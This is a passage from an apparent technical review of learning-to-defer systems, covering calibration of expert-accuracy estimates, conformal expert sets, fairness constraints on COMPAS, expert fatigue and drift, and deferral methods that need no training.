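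Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the theory on hate-speech detection, with six pre-trained models, 14 data sets and 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration predicted the benefit of isotonic regression with a squared correlation of 0.88. The ECE predicted it very poorly, because many miscalibrated estimates were already on the right side of the threshold. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Fine-tuning the last layer, or training a new model on both the inputs and the old probabilities, improved decisions further. These experiments did not involve deferral, but the two-halves example shows that the same limit applies there.

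When the classifier's accuracy varies too, a system with two calibrated estimates can be less accurate than either the classifier or the expert alone. Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of one half of the inputs and 80% of the other, and its confidence matches those accuracies. The expert is right on 50% and 90% of the same halves, and the system again estimates the expert's accuracy as 0.7 everywhere. The system then defers the first half and keeps the second, which is the reverse of the best division, and is right on 65% of all inputs. The classifier or the expert alone would reach 70%, and the best division would reach 75%.

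Recalibrating the expert's estimate separately at each level of the classifier's confidence would fix this case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues test a related method that recalibrates separately within regions of the input space. It used far less computation than training a new model on top of the old one, but improved decisions less.

### Telling people the risk

After a deferral, a user may want to know the risk that the expert is wrong, $1-\hat a$. Suppose a clinic orders a second reading whenever this risk exceeds 10%. If $\hat a$ is clipped to one for an image, the clinic won't order a second reading, even if the dermatologist is wrong on a quarter of such images. This use depends on the actual size of the estimate, so the false peak at zero risk in the 2022 simulation matters even though the decisions to defer could still be right.

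Verma and Nalisnick argue that sound probabilities also protect experts from bad advice. They cite a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, which found that AI systems can mislead even initially confident physicians into wrong diagnoses.

Calibration over all patients is not enough for this purpose, because an expert can be much worse on one group, as the simulated dermatologist was on melanomas. A clinic should check the estimates within the groups it cares about.

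*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies a related problem, in which a person makes every decision and the model only advises. The person has to combine their own confidence in a prediction with the model's. The paper shows that a rational person can decide optimally if the two confidences are aligned, which means roughly that the outcome never becomes less likely as both rise. Calibrating the model's confidence separately at each level of the person's confidence is sufficient for alignment. This resembles the repair for the system that was worse than either party alone, with a human in place of the classifier.

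Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people who played an online card game with a model's help. Players tended to decide better when the model's confidence was better aligned with their own, and recalibrating the model's confidence at each level of the players' confidence improved both alignment and decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a system that learns from experience can learn the best decision policy more efficiently when alignment is perfect. All three studies concern the model's confidence in an outcome, so they support reporting calibrated estimates of expert accuracy only by analogy.

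### Choosing a set of experts

Asking one expert makes sense if every consultation costs money. If the main concern is delay, a clinic can message several dermatologists at once. Verma and colleagues applied conformal inference to the accuracy estimates to choose which experts to ask. This technique uses held-out data to set a threshold so that the selected set contains what it should with a chosen probability. The guarantee does not require good estimates, but bad ones make the sets larger.

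For each held-out image, the naive score adds up the experts' estimated accuracies, from highest to lowest, until every expert who was right is included. With estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1.7 if the top two experts were right, and 2.0 if the expert with 0.3 was right as well. If the best expert may be missed on at most 10% of images, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the held-out scores. For a new image, experts are added to the set in the same order until the sum of their estimates passes the threshold.

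Verma and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with ten experts. On each class, some experts were always right, and ideally the set would contain exactly those. When the other experts were always wrong, the sets were too large under both losses, but the one-vs-all sets were much closer to the right size. The paper attributes this to one-vs-all's better calibration. A plausible reason for the larger softmax sets is that errors in the class scores multiply all the softmax estimates on an image by the same factor. These errors change the sum of the estimates from image to image, so a threshold high enough for images with inflated sums lets in extra experts on other images.

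The naive score failed under both losses when the other experts guessed. With two reliable experts and eight guessers on ten classes, at least one guesser is right on $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, of the images. The score then has to cover experts far enough down the list to include the guesser who was right, which raises the threshold.

Their regularized rule includes expert $j$ if the estimate $s_j$ satisfies

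$$s_j+\beta(s_j-\kappa)>1-\lambda,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad s_j>\frac{1-\lambda+\beta\kappa}{1+\beta}.$$

They tune the constants on held-out data to limit how often the sets omit experts who are right. Under this rule, both losses gave sets of nearly the right size, and softmax did slightly better when two to five experts were reliable and the rest were guessers. The rearranged formula suggests why one-vs-all lost its advantage. The rule applies a single cut-off to the estimates, so if a loss distorts them without changing their order, tuning shifts the cut-off to compensate. The test was also easy, because the experts' true accuracies were either 1 or at most 0.1.

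When only one or two experts were reliable, a majority vote within the conformal sets was correct on about 90% of images. Always using the top five experts was correct on less than 80%, since two reliable experts cannot outvote three others. With three or more reliable experts, the two methods were equally accurate.

### Constraints imposed after training

An organisation may want to limit a particular kind of error, or differences between groups of people, without retraining the system. Charusaie and Samadi show that the best rule gives each option a value, which is its probability of being right minus a penalty for its contribution to the constraint, and picks the option with the highest value. Held-out data determine the weight of the penalty. For most constraints, the expert's accuracy $a(x)$ is not enough to compute the penalty for deferring:

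| Constraint | What the system has to estimate besides $\eta(x)$ and $a(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Limit on deferrals | nothing |
| Limit on errors for true class $k$ | probability that the label is $k$ and the expert misses it |
| Similar rates of positive decisions in two groups | probability that the expert answers "yes" |
| Similar rates of correct positive decisions in two groups | probability that the expert answers "yes" and is right |
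| Few automatic answers on unfamiliar inputs | how much more common the input is among unfamiliar data |

When some errors are worse than others, an estimate of an expert's overall accuracy, however well calibrated, is not enough to decide whether to defer. Suppose a clinic scores a correct answer as 1 and subtracts 2 for each missed malignant lesion. For a lesion with benign and malignant probabilities $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$, the answer "benign" is worth $0.8-2\times0.2=0.4$ and "malignant" is worth 0.2. Dr A is right on 70% of such lesions when they are benign and 20% when they are malignant, while Dr B is right on 55% and 80%. Both have an overall accuracy of 0.6. Dr A misses a malignant lesion with probability 0.16, so deferring to Dr A is worth $0.6-2\times0.16=0.28$, and the system should answer "benign" itself. Dr B does so with probability 0.04, so deferring to Dr B is worth 0.52, and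 the system should defer.

Charusaie and Samadi's guarantees depend on errors at individual inputs. If the estimated penalties can be off by $\varepsilon'$, one has to tighten the constraint by $\varepsilon'$ plus a margin for the finite sample. They also prove that training a rule on "defer" and "don't defer" labels can fail, because each label combines whether the expert was right with whether the classifier was right. Two populations can produce identical deferral labels even though the best rule for one raises the error on the other from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

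They tested the method on COMPAS, a data set about whether criminal defendants reoffend, with real human predictions for 1,000 cases. It produced smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, but was not necessarily more accurate when the constraint was loose. On census data, with a simulated expert who was right for 85% of white people and 60% of non-white people, the limits they set also held on the test data.

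### Tired experts and changed data

An estimate calibrated during training can become wrong when the expert's accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The best deferral rule then uses the expert's accuracy on the given input at the given time. An estimate that ignores time may match the expert's average accuracy over the day but be wrong at every hour, just as the constant 0.7 was wrong on both halves of the inputs.

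Mou and colleagues simulated experts on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over a session. With the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, a softmax system that ignored time reached 90.4% accuracy, and a version with a separate deferral output for each time step reached 93.8%. A recurrent version that also received the expert's latest observed result reached 93.7%, or 93.3% without that feedback, so most of the gain came from learning how the annotator's accuracy changed over a session. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that pattern, by up to 0.58 points in the tests with temporary drops in accuracy. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, although with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest of the three gains could be due to chance.

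Mou and colleagues' system observes whether the expert was right only on the inputs it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect a recovery, so they suggest deferring occasionally to check. Saketos and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they learn whether the language model was right only when an expert reviews the question. If the first three reviewed answers at some confidence level are correct, the observed accuracy is 100%, and a system that relies on that figure will never send another such question for review. They use a lower bound on the accuracy instead, which keeps the system deferring until it has enough evidence.

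Changed inputs can also make the classifier's confidence unreliable, and deferral depends on comparing that confidence with the expert's accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks for satellite images on altered data. Confident errors made up 9.9% of the test samples on average, and confidence no longer separated right from wrong predictions well enough to guide deferral. A system using such a classifier would keep the inputs it got confidently wrong, even if it knew the expert's accuracy exactly. Recalibrating on old data would not help, since those data do not contain the change. The constraint on unfamiliar inputs in Charusaie and Samadi's framework addresses this problem directly, provided the system can recognize such inputs without relying on the classifier's confidence.

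### Deferring without estimates of expert accuracy

Some methods avoid estimating the expert's accuracy at each input. Narasimhan and colleagues also propose training a classifier first and then a rejector that predicts only whether deferring is worthwhile. At the minimum of its loss, with a sigmoid output, the rejector's output is

$$\frac{\text{classifier's error rate}}{\text{classifier's error rate}+\text{expert's error rate}+c},$$

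and the system defers when this exceeds one half. Without a cost, error rates of 0.2 for the classifier and 0.1 for the expert give 0.67, and so do error rates of 0.02 and 0.01. The output is enough for the decision but useless for reporting risk, and a new cost requires training the rejector again. On synthetic data, where a linear model could not estimate the probabilities well, the rejector beat the method that subtracts the cost from the estimates. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the estimates had a slight edge.

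*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that requires no training for deferral. It applies conformal inference to an existing classifier to form a set of plausible labels for each image. The classifier answers if the set contains one label. If there are several, the system picks the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart, according to a small record of past answers. Adding an expert requires only such a record. On skin lesions and CIFAR-10H, the method needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert than trained systems to match their accuracy when data were scarce.

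The method still relies on an estimate of expert accuracy, but for a group of labels instead of a single image, so it cannot detect that a dermatologist struggles with certain melanomas and not others. Its score also ignores answers outside the plausible set. If an expert saw 100 lesions whose true labels were in that set, got 40 right, confused 10 with another plausible label and gave an implausible label to the other 50, the score is $40/50=0.8$, although the expert was right on only 40%. Because the system never compares this score with the classifier's confidence, it may defer an ambiguous image to an expert who is less accurate than the classifier.
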